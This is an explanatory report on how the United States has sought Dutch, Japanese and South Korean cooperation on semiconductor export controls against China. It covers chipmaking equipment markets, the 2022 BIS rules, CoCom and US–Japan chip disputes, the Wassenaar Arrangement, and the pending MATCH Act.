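# Allied coordination on semiconductor export controls: the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

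## What is controlled, who makes it, and why Washington needs allies

Semiconductor export controls require companies to get their government's permission before sending chips, or the machines, software and know-how for making them, to certain countries or customers. Since 2018 the United States has used these controls to keep China from making the most advanced chips. American firms build many of the machines needed to make these chips, and Dutch and Japanese firms build most of the others. Two South Korean companies run some of the largest foreign-owned chip plants in China. American officials have therefore spent years negotiating with the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments over what their companies may sell, repair and install in China.

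### Making a chip, and who builds the machines

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. A chip plant, or fab, builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer, and most layers pass through a similar sequence of machines. A deposition machine lays down a film of material, sometimes only a few atoms thick, and a coater spreads a light-sensitive resist over it. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the resist, and a developer washes part of the resist away, leaving the pattern. An etching machine then cuts that pattern into the film below. Cleaning machines strip off the leftover resist, and polishing machines flatten the surface for the next layer. Inspection and measurement machines check for faults throughout.

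The round repeats many times. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, count more than 80 lithography steps in making one modern "7-nanometre" processor. The nanometre figure, or "node", is a rough label for a generation of chips, and a smaller number means that more transistors fit on the chip.

No company makes the machines for every step of chipmaking. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes lithography machines, and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon compete with it mainly in older types. Applied Materials, in California, has the widest range (deposition, etching, polishing and more) but makes no lithography machines. Two other Californian firms are Lam Research, which concentrates on etching, deposition and cleaning, and KLA, which concentrates on inspection and measurement. Tokyo Electron makes coaters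 and developers as well as machines for etching, deposition and cleaning. Screen, in Kyoto, specialises in cleaning.

Worldwide sales of chip manufacturing equipment, including test machines, were $136.2 billion in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. ASML sold the most, at $27.5 billion or about a fifth of the total, followed by Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which investigated these five firms, put their combined market share at 80 to 85 per cent in its October 2025 report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*.

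For export controls, a firm's overall size matters less than how many other firms can supply the same production step. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has calculated each country's market share for each type of machine, most recently for 2024. The shares are based on the worldwide sales revenue that companies report to TechInsights, grouped by the supplier's country, not the buyer's. Ownership can determine the supplier's country. For example, CSET counts Mattson Technology, an American-based firm that Beijing E-Town bought in 2016, as Chinese.

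| Type of machine | Leading firms | Share of world sales revenue, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% |
| Dry etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | United States 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International (Dutch) | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% |
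| Polishing | Applied Materials, Hwatsing (Chinese) | United States 60% |

The table understates Tokyo Electron's position. *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026), from the investor-research firm Envalith, puts the company's share of the world market in 2025 at 91 per cent for coaters and developers and 23 per cent for dry etching. A fab that buys lithography machines from ASML will usually run them beside Tokyo Electron coaters.

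### EUV and immersion DUV

Two kinds of lithography machine come up in every dispute between the allies. The newer kind uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A laser produces the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second, and mirrors steer it because almost every material, including glass, would absorb it. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs between $150 million and $400 million. Only ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019.

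The older kind uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. In an immersion DUV machine, a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer sharpens the image. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, ASML accounts for about 90 per cent of shipments. Nikon is the other established maker.

An immersion machine needs several passes to print the finest features of an advanced chip. In this method, called multi-patterning, a fab splits the pattern for a layer into two, three or four coarser ones and exposes them in turn. The method is practical because only the dozen or so most critical layers of a 7-nanometre chip need it. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that it takes one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as an EUV line. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had no EUV machines but was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022. Fedasiuk and Torres cite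 outside estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than that of TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, and that as few as one in five of the chips are usable.

The ban on EUV has made advanced chips expensive for China to produce, but not impossible, and the debate is now about older machines, which face much looser rules. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP in late 2025, restrictions on the newer immersion models covered all of China, while restrictions on older models covered only particular Chinese companies. Both the committee and the American Enterprise Institute want that gap closed, and they use their accounts of how much China gains from it to argue their case.

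### Memory chips and the Korean plants

Processors are logic chips, which perform calculations. Memory chips store data, and the two main types are DRAM and NAND flash. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on and loses it when the power goes off. NAND flash, used in phones and solid-state drives, keeps data without power, and its makers add capacity by stacking more layers of cells. High-bandwidth memory, a stack of DRAM chips that sits next to an AI processor and feeds it data, made up 23 per cent of the DRAM market by sales in 2025, according to the market-research firm Gartner (2026).

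Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, are the largest memory makers. In 2025 Samsung earned 9.1 per cent of the world's revenue from all chips and SK Hynix 7.6 per cent, according to Gartner. Most of their production is in South Korea, but Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. The three Chinese sites use American, Dutch and Japanese machines, and they keep needing new ones to keep up with each generation of memory. South Korea is therefore involved in the export controls chiefly as a buyer of chipmaking equipment, while the Netherlands and Japan are involved as sellers.

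### Licences and the four kinds of control

A licence is a government's permission for a given export. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for dual-use items, which are goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. A licence requirement may block few exports or nearly all of them, depending on how officials treat applications. Their policy can range from near-automatic approval to a presumption of denial, under which they refuse unless there is a special reason to agree. BIS blacklisted SMIC in 2020 but chose a permissive policy and kept granting licences for sales of chipmaking equipment to the company.

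*Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, sorts the American rules by what triggers them. A list-based control depends on what the item is. In October 2022 BIS added an entry to its control list, 3B090, for certain advanced chipmaking equipment, and any such machine bound for China has since needed a licence, whoever the customer is. A list needs a technical threshold, so companies can design products that fall just short of it. Nvidia, the American designer of AI chips, responded to the 2022 limits by cutting the speed at which its chips exchange data and selling the slower versions in China.

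An end-user control depends on who receives the item. The main American instrument is the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and institutions to which exports need a licence. It includes Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design company. Companies can restructure faster than officials can list them. Huawei, for example, sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese state-backed consortium in November 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS never listed Honor, which resumed dealing with American suppliers.

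An end-use control depends on what the item is for. Under an October 2022 rule, even an unlisted American pump or valve needs a licence if the exporter knows it will help make advanced chips at a plant in China. This knowledge requirement is the control's weak point, because an exporter who is honestly unaware of the final use may not have broken any rule.

A services control restricts what people do, even when the goods involved are unrestricted. The American version bars US citizens and companies from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, so an American engineer may need a licence to repair a Japanese machine there.

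### The rules of 7 October 2022

Until 2022 the United States had controlled exports mainly company by company, through the Entity List. BIS's rules of 7 October 2022 applied to China as a country and used all four kinds of control together. They restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and of anything destined for a Chinese supercomputer. They also restricted the means of making such chips, through the equipment entry, the end-use control on fabs and the limits on American personnel.

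The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set the fab control's thresholds for advanced chips at logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres or below with non-planar transistors, DRAM of 18 nanometres or less, and NAND with 128 layers or more. Chinese-owned plants making such chips faced a presumption of denial. BIS would decide case by case for plants in China owned by foreign multinationals, including Samsung and SK Hynix.

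The stated purpose was military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) wrote in the rule that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to improve autonomous weapons and electronic warfare, and to model nuclear explosions and hypersonic missiles. It also cited the use of AI to monitor Chinese citizens and China's announced aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. Earlier controls had depended on whether an exporter knew of a forbidden weapons use. BIS argued that this was nearly impossible to establish under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which puts civilian research and industry at the service of the armed forces, so the new rules covered all advanced chipmaking in China.

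A control that broad also slows China's civilian economy, and some officials spoke as if that were welcome. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said of China's position in AI and chip design, "No way are we going to let them catch up." Allied governments had to judge whether they were joining a security measure or an American effort to stay ahead, and the public record supports either interpretation.

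### Why American controls alone would leak

Suppose BIS refuses Lam Research a licence to sell an etching machine to a Chinese fab. If Japanese law allows the sale, the fab can buy one from Tokyo Electron instead. Lam then loses the revenue, and China ends up with much the same capacity as before. The industry calls this backfill, and War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China’s Chip Supply* pointed to the strong commercial incentive that foreign firms would have to do it. Washington depends even more on allies in lithography, because there is no American rival to ASML whose exports it could stop. US law can reach some foreign-made machines through the American parts or technology in them, but using it that way means overruling an ally about the ally's own company.

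US controls could have an effect even without allies, because a fab needs every production step and one missing machine with no substitute can hold up a whole line. In 2022 American firms had several products that were this hard to replace. Time's *The Only Way the U.S. Can Win the Tech War with China* called American technology "a critical and nearly irreplaceable input" in design software, manufacturing equipment and components. It still urged Washington to make the controls multilateral, since that position may not last when competitors have every reason to catch up. US officials agreed. One told Reuters, in remarks quoted by CSIS, that the unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us."

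Allied governments can generally add a machine to a national control list, but CSIS found that most of them lack counterparts to the other American tools. Even if the allies agreed completely, Chinese toolmakers could replace some of the foreign machines. They already had 11 per cent of world sales in dry etching in 2024, and TechInsights reports that they gained business in 2025 as foreign suppliers pulled back from China. They had almost nothing in lithography, and less than 1 per cent in atomic layer deposition, the most exacting way of laying down a film. Allied controls have the most effect on machines like these, and for lithography they depend on the Dutch and Japanese governments.

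How Washington should seek its allies' cooperation has been in dispute from the start. BIS said in October 2022 that it had "briefed and consulted with close allies". NBR's *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on the PRC* records that Elizabeth Economy, then an adviser at the Commerce Department, asked, "Is the U.S. coordinating, or informing its allies?" Four years later, Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would give allies a deadline to match American equipment controls and extend US controls to their firms if they did not. Five other EU states backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," said Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner. The bill's sponsors hoped to pass it with the annual defence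 bill, but IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that a senator had warned it might have to wait.

### Timeline, 2018 to December 2026

- August 2018: The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS its present legal powers.
- 2019: The Dutch government begins to block exports of EUV machines to China.
- 2020: BIS extends US law to foreign-made chips for Huawei and puts SMIC on the Entity List.
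- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China as a whole.
- January 2023: American, Dutch and Japanese officials reportedly reach an informal understanding on equipment.
- Mid-2023: Japan and the Netherlands introduce licence requirements for more types of chipmaking equipment.
- October 2023: BIS tightens its chip and equipment rules.
- September 2024: The Netherlands widens its licensing of immersion DUV machines.
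- December 2024: BIS lists 140 more companies and claims authority over more foreign-made equipment.
- September 2025: BIS withdraws the exemptions of Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants, effective 31 December.
- By April 2026: Fifteen members of Congress from both parties have introduced the MATCH Act.
- December 2026: The MATCH Act is still before Congress and may slip to 2027.

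## Cold War controls and the US–Japan chip disputes

The United States first organised its allies' export controls in 1949, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which targeted the Soviet Union and its satellites. CoCom lasted until 1994, and some American specialists want something like it again. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein have proposed "CoCom's daughter", a new body aimed at China, Russia and other authoritarian states. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025), political scientists at Dartmouth College, advise against it. They argue that CoCom had better conditions than any successor would, and that its members still quarrelled bitterly.

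### How CoCom worked

CoCom opened in Paris in January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Eight more countries, including Japan, had joined by 1953. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, but South Korea never did.

No treaty bound CoCom's members. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's research office for science and technology, doubted that the founders had put their agreement in writing. Each government agreed to apply the group's unanimous decisions under its own law. West German officials told the office that CoCom would probably collapse if parliaments had to ratify it, because the French and others would not acknowledge it in public. Italy, where the Communist Party had just won nearly a third of the national vote, was reluctant to admit its membership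 even though an Italian chaired the committee.

CoCom members kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods such as computers, jet engines and machine tools. The industrial list caused most of the arguments. Its first part named goods that no member would sell to a communist country without the others' permission, and its second part set limits on quantity. Goods on the third part could be sold, but the exporting government had to monitor how the buyer used them and report the sale to CoCom.

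A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its government to seek an exception. National delegates met weekly to consider the requests, and a single objection could block one. They approved nearly all of them. In 1977 they rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. American exporters also made the most requests, about two-fifths of the total between 1974 and 1977, largely because they led the world in computers. The Europeans called this hypocrisy. They also complained that Washington delayed their requests far beyond the 18 days the rules allowed, and some suspected it of holding up competitors. Congress's auditors instead found that the American review was too elaborate to meet the deadline and that some of the officials running it did not know there was one.

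CoCom could not enforce the veto. A government could declare a "national interest exception" and make a sale that the others had refused, though a State Department official could recall only about a dozen cases in 30 years. More often, governments kept an awkward sale off CoCom's agenda and settled it privately. Punishing firms that broke the rules was left to national courts.

### Money, fear and technology

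The allies may have cooperated because they depended on American aid. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with the East was about $1.8 billion. Bown (2023) argues in *The Return of Export Controls* that the early lists reflected mainly American interests because of this dependence. Congress tried to make the threat of losing aid explicit in the Battle Act of 1951, which required Washington to end aid to countries that sold restricted goods to the Soviet bloc. The act let the president make exceptions, and no president ever cut off a country's aid under it.

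Mastanduno's earlier research gives more weight to fear of the Soviet Union. According to his *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988), Commerce and Defense officials suggested in early 1950 that the United States coerce its allies, but the State Department's opposition prevailed. The Korean War, which began that June, then did much to persuade the allies. After the fighting stopped, they pressed for relief, and in 1954 CoCom cut its embargo list from 270 items to 167. American officials obtained better enforcement in tacit exchange.

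The timing supports Mastanduno. In 1954 American aid to Western Europe, at $2.9 billion, was still larger than Western Europe's trade with the East, at $2.0 billion. Washington could have used that aid as leverage, but it still conceded the shorter list. Aid helped bring governments into CoCom, but the length of the list depended on how threatened they felt. The committee survived for decades after the aid had dwindled. Japan had its own reasons to stay, including its territorial dispute with Moscow. The CoCom list also gave Tokyo an excuse when a communist neighbour asked for something Japan did not want to sell.

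By the 1980s, the United States' main source of leverage was access to its technology. In *The United States Defiant*, Mastanduno (1991) describes how the Reagan administration threatened to withhold American components from firms in friendly countries and persuaded several states outside CoCom, including South Korea, to tighten their controls. This leverage weakened as the United States used it, because Europe and Japan now had first-rate manufacturers and foreign firms began to avoid American suppliers.

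### Two pipelines

American pressure on allies had already shown its limits in 1962, when Washington tried to stop allied firms from selling wide steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It took the matter to NATO because it knew Britain would block it in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel signed contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan did not cooperate. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and spurred the Soviet Union to make more of its own pipe. Many Europeans believed the real purpose was to protect American oil companies from cheap Soviet oil. The office thought this suspicion might be quite unfounded, but it still persisted in 1979.

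The second dispute, over a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, went further. West European companies had contracted to help build it, and many of its compressors depended on turbines made in Europe under licence from American designs. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American firms from supplying the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the European subsidiaries of American companies and to European firms using American licences, even under contracts they had already signed.

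European governments called the order "contrary to international law". France instructed the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texan company, to deliver its compressors, and Britain told its firms to honour their contracts. Washington then penalised the companies for obeying them. American farmers were still selling grain to the Soviet Union, which made the dispute worse. "We have been deeply wounded by a friend," said Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and usually Reagan's closest ally. In November 1982 Reagan withdrew the sanctions, which had done the Soviet Union little harm.

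Opponents of the MATCH Act, the pending bill to extend American equipment controls to allied firms, can point to 1982 as a warning. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that the parallel is weak because Reagan gave his order with little consultation, whereas Washington has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years. It adds that the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy supply, while chipmaking equipment matters chiefly to particular companies. These differences may well make a full revolt less likely. But much of the European anger in 1982 was about jurisdiction, and years of negotiation do not give Washington authority over a Dutch company's exports without the Dutch government's agreement.

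### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The dispute five years later concerned a sale that CoCom's rules plainly forbade. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, had turned down Soviet requests for advanced milling machines. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it reversed that decision after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. The French government later defended those sales by saying the machines were only "slightly above" the limits. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that its computer-controlled machines for cutting large propellers were a simpler model, then shipped them to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers.

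An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale to CoCom in 1985, but Japanese investigators accepted the firm's denials. The affair became public in 1987, when American officials linked the machines to quieter propellers on Soviet submarines, which NATO was finding harder to track. It is uncertain how much the machines contributed to the quieting, because Soviet submarines had already been improving and an American naval spy ring had warned Moscow how easily the older ones could be heard.

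Angry members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports of the company's products. The final law, part of the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, was milder. For three years, it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm and, with exceptions, barred federal agencies from buying from Toshiba Machine's parent, Toshiba. A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen, about $16,000 at the time. Bown contrasts this light penalty with the Toshiba group's annual revenue of $17 billion. But Japan also lengthened prison terms for illegal exports and hired more inspectors.

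The Toshiba sanctions were easier to justify than the pipeline order because Japan and Norway had both accepted the rule that the companies broke, and Congress used its control of the American market instead of claiming authority over a sale between foreigners. But the episode also showed the weakness of an agreement that each member enforced for itself, since an unpunished French sale had helped to bring about a worse Japanese one.

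### The 1986 Semiconductor Agreement

Many Japanese saw the Toshiba sanctions as part of a separate, already open conflict between the United States and Japan over trade in memory chips. Toshiba was one of the world's leading makers of these chips. Japanese companies had taken most of the DRAM market by the mid-1980s. Intel stopped making DRAM in 1985, and American chipmakers accused their Japanese rivals of selling below cost abroad while keeping foreign chips out of Japan.

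The two governments signed the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement in September 1986. Washington suspended its anti-dumping cases, and in return Japanese firms agreed not to sell certain memory chips in the United States below price floors. The US Commerce Department calculated a separate floor for each company from its costs. Tokyo also promised to monitor the prices of exports to other countries, so that Japanese firms would not sell cheap chips there instead.

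The provision on access to Japan's market was vaguer. In a confidential side letter, the Japanese government recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would win slightly more than 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years, up from roughly 10 per cent. American officials treated this as a commitment, while Japanese officials said they had only acknowledged the industry's expectation.

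In April 1987 Reagan decided that Japan was not honouring the chip agreement and put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers, televisions and power tools. He lifted some of them later that year as the dumping stopped. The rest remained until a new agreement in 1991 openly stated the 20 per cent figure for foreign firms' share of Japan's chip market, which they passed at the end of 1992. The price floors worked less well. Memory prices rose sharply in 1988, which hurt American computer makers and enriched the Japanese producers that the floors were meant to restrain. Samsung, then a newcomer, also gained.

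The 1986 agreement, sometimes cited as the first chip war, had almost the opposite purpose to an export control. The United States wanted Japan to buy more American chips, and the measure of success was higher revenue for American companies. A security control requires a country's own companies to give up sales, and it succeeds if the rival's armed forces are weaker than they would otherwise have been. A trade dispute can be settled by agreeing on a price or a market share, whereas CoCom's members drastically shortened their control lists only when the Soviet threat receded.

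Security and commercial concerns were hard to separate in practice. CSET's *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* reports that many Americans feared Japan would turn its commercial strength into military power. Friedberg (1991) examines the dispute over the FSX, a fighter aircraft that the United States and Japan planned to develop together. Critics in Washington worried less about defence than about teaching a future competitor to build aircraft.

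### How far the comparison holds

The Cold War comparison fits worst on trade. Lind and Mastanduno put the Warsaw Pact's share of CoCom members' trade at 10 per cent at most, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* adds that the communist economies had largely isolated themselves by choice. China, by contrast, is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea and Germany. SK Hynix's chairman said "We won't be able to recover" when asked about giving up the Chinese market.

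The allies also disagree about how much of a danger China poses. Nearly all of CoCom's members belonged to alliances organised against the Soviet Union, and crises over Berlin and Cuba reinforced their sense of threat. Today, Japan has a territorial dispute with China and has moved closer to Washington, South Korea fears being drawn into a war between the United States and China, and the Netherlands faces no direct Chinese threat. If the length of CoCom's list depended on shared fear, as the events of 1950 to 1954 suggest, Washington should expect its partners to accept only a much shorter list now.

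Lind and Mastanduno argue that today's coalition shares an advantage with CoCom, because the technology is concentrated among the United States and its close allies. For some machines the position is better than it was then. Several countries could make steel pipe in 1962, whereas ASML has no rival in EUV machines. For lithography as a whole, Washington needs to persuade two governments instead of sixteen. But it has less to bargain with than in 1949, when American firms had a near monopoly of strategic goods, because a Dutch company holds the monopoly in lithography.

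China would be a more capable target than the Soviet Union was, even for a complete embargo. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". Lind and Mastanduno attribute much of the Soviet lag to the Soviet economy itself, which obtained much Western technology but could not use it well. Managers at one Soviet chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it told workers to use both hands and make three turns anticlockwise. Chinese firms have been much better at absorbing foreign technology. In solar power they built on Australian research and Californian investment, and China now accounts for 80 per cent of the world's solar cell exports.

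## Consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement and agreements among fewer states

CoCom's members closed it on 31 March 1994 but kept applying its control lists nationally while they negotiated a successor. They agreed on one in December 1995 in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague, and the Wassenaar Arrangement began operating in 1996 with 33 members. These included South Korea and Russia, which had been the core of the Soviet Union, CoCom's main target. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page now lists 42 members, which do not include China or Taiwan.

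An export control is multilateral when the members of a standing body such as Wassenaar have agreed on it, plurilateral when a few supplier states adopt it in parallel outside any such body, and unilateral when one state acts alone. The legal form hardly differs, because in every case a national government writes the rule and issues the licences. The terms describe how governments arrived at a control, so a control can change category even if its text stays the same. For example, the American equipment controls of October 2022 were unilateral until the Netherlands and Japan introduced partly similar ones in 2023.

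The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has described the same controls as both coordinated with partners and unilateral. In *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), it described a set of new controls as the product of "extensive discussions with international partners". A few pages later, it wrote that BIS was "also unilaterally controlling these items" because the multilateral regime had not adopted them.

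### How an item reaches the Wassenaar list

Wassenaar's members keep a munitions list with 22 main entries and a dual-use list with nine categories. Chips and the machines that make them fall under the dual-use list's electronics category. National specialists in the Experts Group review proposed changes, and all the members then decide on them at the Plenary, normally held each December in Vienna. Each government writes the changes into its own regulations, so the dates they take effect vary by country. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston estimate in their CSIS report on allied legal powers that adding an item can take up to three years even in favourable conditions.

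The Plenary decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. The founding text, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), has no procedure for expelling a member, so Russia would have to agree to its own removal. The WTO describes the members' decisions as "politically binding", but some members have interpreted that commitment loosely. Russia and Ukraine put on record that they regarded the dual-use list as a reference to help them choose what to control. France shared this reservation until 2009.

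Russia has vetoed additions to both lists since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to *U.S. Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Covington. Covington adds that a few other states have also vetoed additions, which suggests that Russia's departure alone would not restore agreement.

The members keep their deliberations confidential, so outsiders have to judge the damage largely by results. The European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes that Wassenaar and the other control regimes made in 2024. In December 2025, however, the members revised their entries on lasers, imaging sensors, parachutes and ceramic composites, and dropped some temperature sensors that no longer mattered militarily. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025),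 which reports these changes, does not mention chipmaking equipment or quantum computing. Members can apparently still maintain the lists together, but governments have had to use other channels to control the technologies over which the great powers compete. South Korea chairs the next Plenary, due this month.

### National discretion and the absence of a target

Wassenaar's founders dropped CoCom's veto over individual sales and made each export the "sole responsibility" of the exporting state. Russia belonged to the new body, so a veto would have let it block Western exports.

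Instead, the members report some of their decisions to each other. A government that refuses a licence to sell one of the more sensitive dual-use items to a buyer outside the group must tell the other members within 60 days, but the refusal does not bind them. If Germany turns down the sale of a sensitive laser to a Chinese company, Japan may backfill by approving an essentially identical sale the next month, and its only duty is to notify the other members.

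The founders also agreed that the Arrangement would "not be directed against any state or group of states" and would not impede genuine civilian trade. They were replacing a body organised against the Soviet bloc, and several former members of that bloc were joining. The first commitment does not stop a government from refusing every application to export a Wassenaar item to China, because each member makes its own licensing decisions. Allen and Goldston therefore go too far, at least for national policy, in reading it as an explicit ban on controls that target one country. The founding text even provides for closer cooperation when "the behaviour of a state" causes serious concern to the members. But they would have to agree by consensus that China was such a state, and there is no prospect of that while Russia is a member.

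### Can the Netherlands and Japan control what Wassenaar does not list?

Critics of American pressure on the allies often argue that Dutch and Japanese law lets both governments control only the exports on the Wassenaar list. Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter make this argument against the MATCH Act in CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* (2026), writing that the two governments "cannot apply unilateral controls" to items that Wassenaar does not cover.

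Since 2023, the Netherlands and Japan have both introduced controls on chipmaking equipment without needing a decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement. In June of that year, the Dutch government announced a licence requirement for equipment that no regime had listed. It relied on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control additional items for reasons of public security or human rights. Japan placed 23 types of chipmaking equipment under licence that summer, using a foreign trade act first passed in 1949. Allen and Goldston conclude from these cases that a lack of legal powers cannot fully explain why the allies were slow to follow Washington.

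A narrower version of the claim is true, because the Dutch and Japanese governments lack most of the American tools other than control lists. The EU and its member states have no counterpart to the Entity List and must use sanctions law to restrict a particular company. Japan's list of restricted buyers covers only those linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Allied controls on unlisted goods and on services are similarly narrow. BIS applied its services control to work on advanced Chinese chips by deciding that such work could support weapons of mass destruction. No ally has made the same judgement. The Netherlands and Japan would probably need new laws to copy these American tools.

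Benson and Linafelter also make a stronger case about permanent commitments. They argue that neither country could simply join a "mini-regime" for DUV lithography, because both would first need long and difficult legislative work. A government can amend or repeal its own national controls, a freedom it would not have under a binding regime.

Governments also have a political reason to prefer Wassenaar. A minister who controls an item because 42 states have agreed to it can tell Beijing that the decision was collective, while one who acts alone has to defend a national choice. Benson and Linafelter note that both governments have moved discreetly to limit Chinese retaliation. It is easier for them to tell Washington that they are unable to act outside Wassenaar than that they are reluctant to, but the record since 2023 suggests they are reluctant.

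### The parallel controls of September 2024

By 2024 a group of Wassenaar members had found a way around the deadlock. Officials from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Spain, Canada and other countries drafted common control-list entries of the kind they would once have proposed to the full Arrangement, and each government then adopted them under its own law. Trade lawyers call the group "Wassenaar minus one". Not every country adopted every entry, and BIS's ordinary licensing chart, which sorts countries into fixed columns, could not show that, for example, Australia controlled one kind of quantum component but not another.

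On 6 September 2024, BIS issued a rule that added 18 entries to the American control list and revised nine others. The entries cover quantum computers and their cooling systems and materials, some dry-etching machines, masks for EUV lithography, scanning electron microscopes for chips, and industrial 3D printers for metal. They also cover the technology for making gate-all-around transistors, which are used in the newest logic chips. In these transistors the gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel on every side.

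American exporters need a licence to send these items to any country, including allies, but BIS waives the requirement, item by item, for countries that have adopted an equivalent control. This waiver is called License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC). For example, an American company can ship a quantum computer to Canada without a licence because Canada controls quantum computers too. It has to apply for a licence to ship one to South Korea, which had not qualified by the end of 2024, or to China. BIS presumes that it will approve applications for South Korea and refuse those for China.

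Eight countries qualified for the license exception for at least one item on the first day, and 14 had qualified by 2 December 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). The Netherlands qualified for everything on the list. Japan qualified for the etching machines, the transistor technology, the microscopes and quantum computers, but not for the EUV masks, the quantum cooling systems or the metal printers. South Korea was not listed for any item.

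The allies coordinated these controls without Russia, and in much less time than a Wassenaar listing might have taken. But the approach had three weaknesses as a model for controlling chipmaking equipment. First, a country qualifies by matching the technical description of an item, so it can adopt the control and still license sales to China more generously than Washington does. Second, the reward is small, because a friendly country that adopts nothing mainly faces paperwork rather than refusals. Third, the list left out immersion DUV machines, which the allies disagree about most. Quantum computing, by contrast, is still a young industry with modest sales to lose.

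American law treats agreements among fewer states as a step toward multilateral control. The Export Control Reform Act requires the government to keep trying to add the items they cover to the regime's list. Since few items could still be added that way, in November 2025 the EU added to its own common list items that its members had endorsed but the regimes had not unanimously accepted.

### Proposals for a standing regime

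The best-known proposal for replacing these improvised arrangements with a permanent body is Wolf and Weinstein's "CoCom's daughter". The designers of any such body would have to decide who belongs, what it controls, how its members vote and what information they share, and each choice would make some other problem harder.

Membership could be limited to the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make the machines that are hardest to replace. But Allen and Goldston also count Germany, South Korea and Taiwan among the economies that control critical points in the supply chain, and a body that excluded them would have gaps in its coverage of parts, materials and memory chips. Including them would require agreement from South Korea, whose companies have plants in China to protect. The body would also have to find a way to include Taiwan, whose membership China would certainly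 oppose.

The members can agree most easily on a list of machines, because they already have the powers to enforce one. Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce, told the Senate in February 2023 that a list alone would not be enough. He said the Dutch and Japanese would not restrict their citizens' work in advanced Chinese fabs, blacklist particular buyers, or control supplies to Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment. Dutch and Japanese firms could therefore keep selling things that their American competitors could not.

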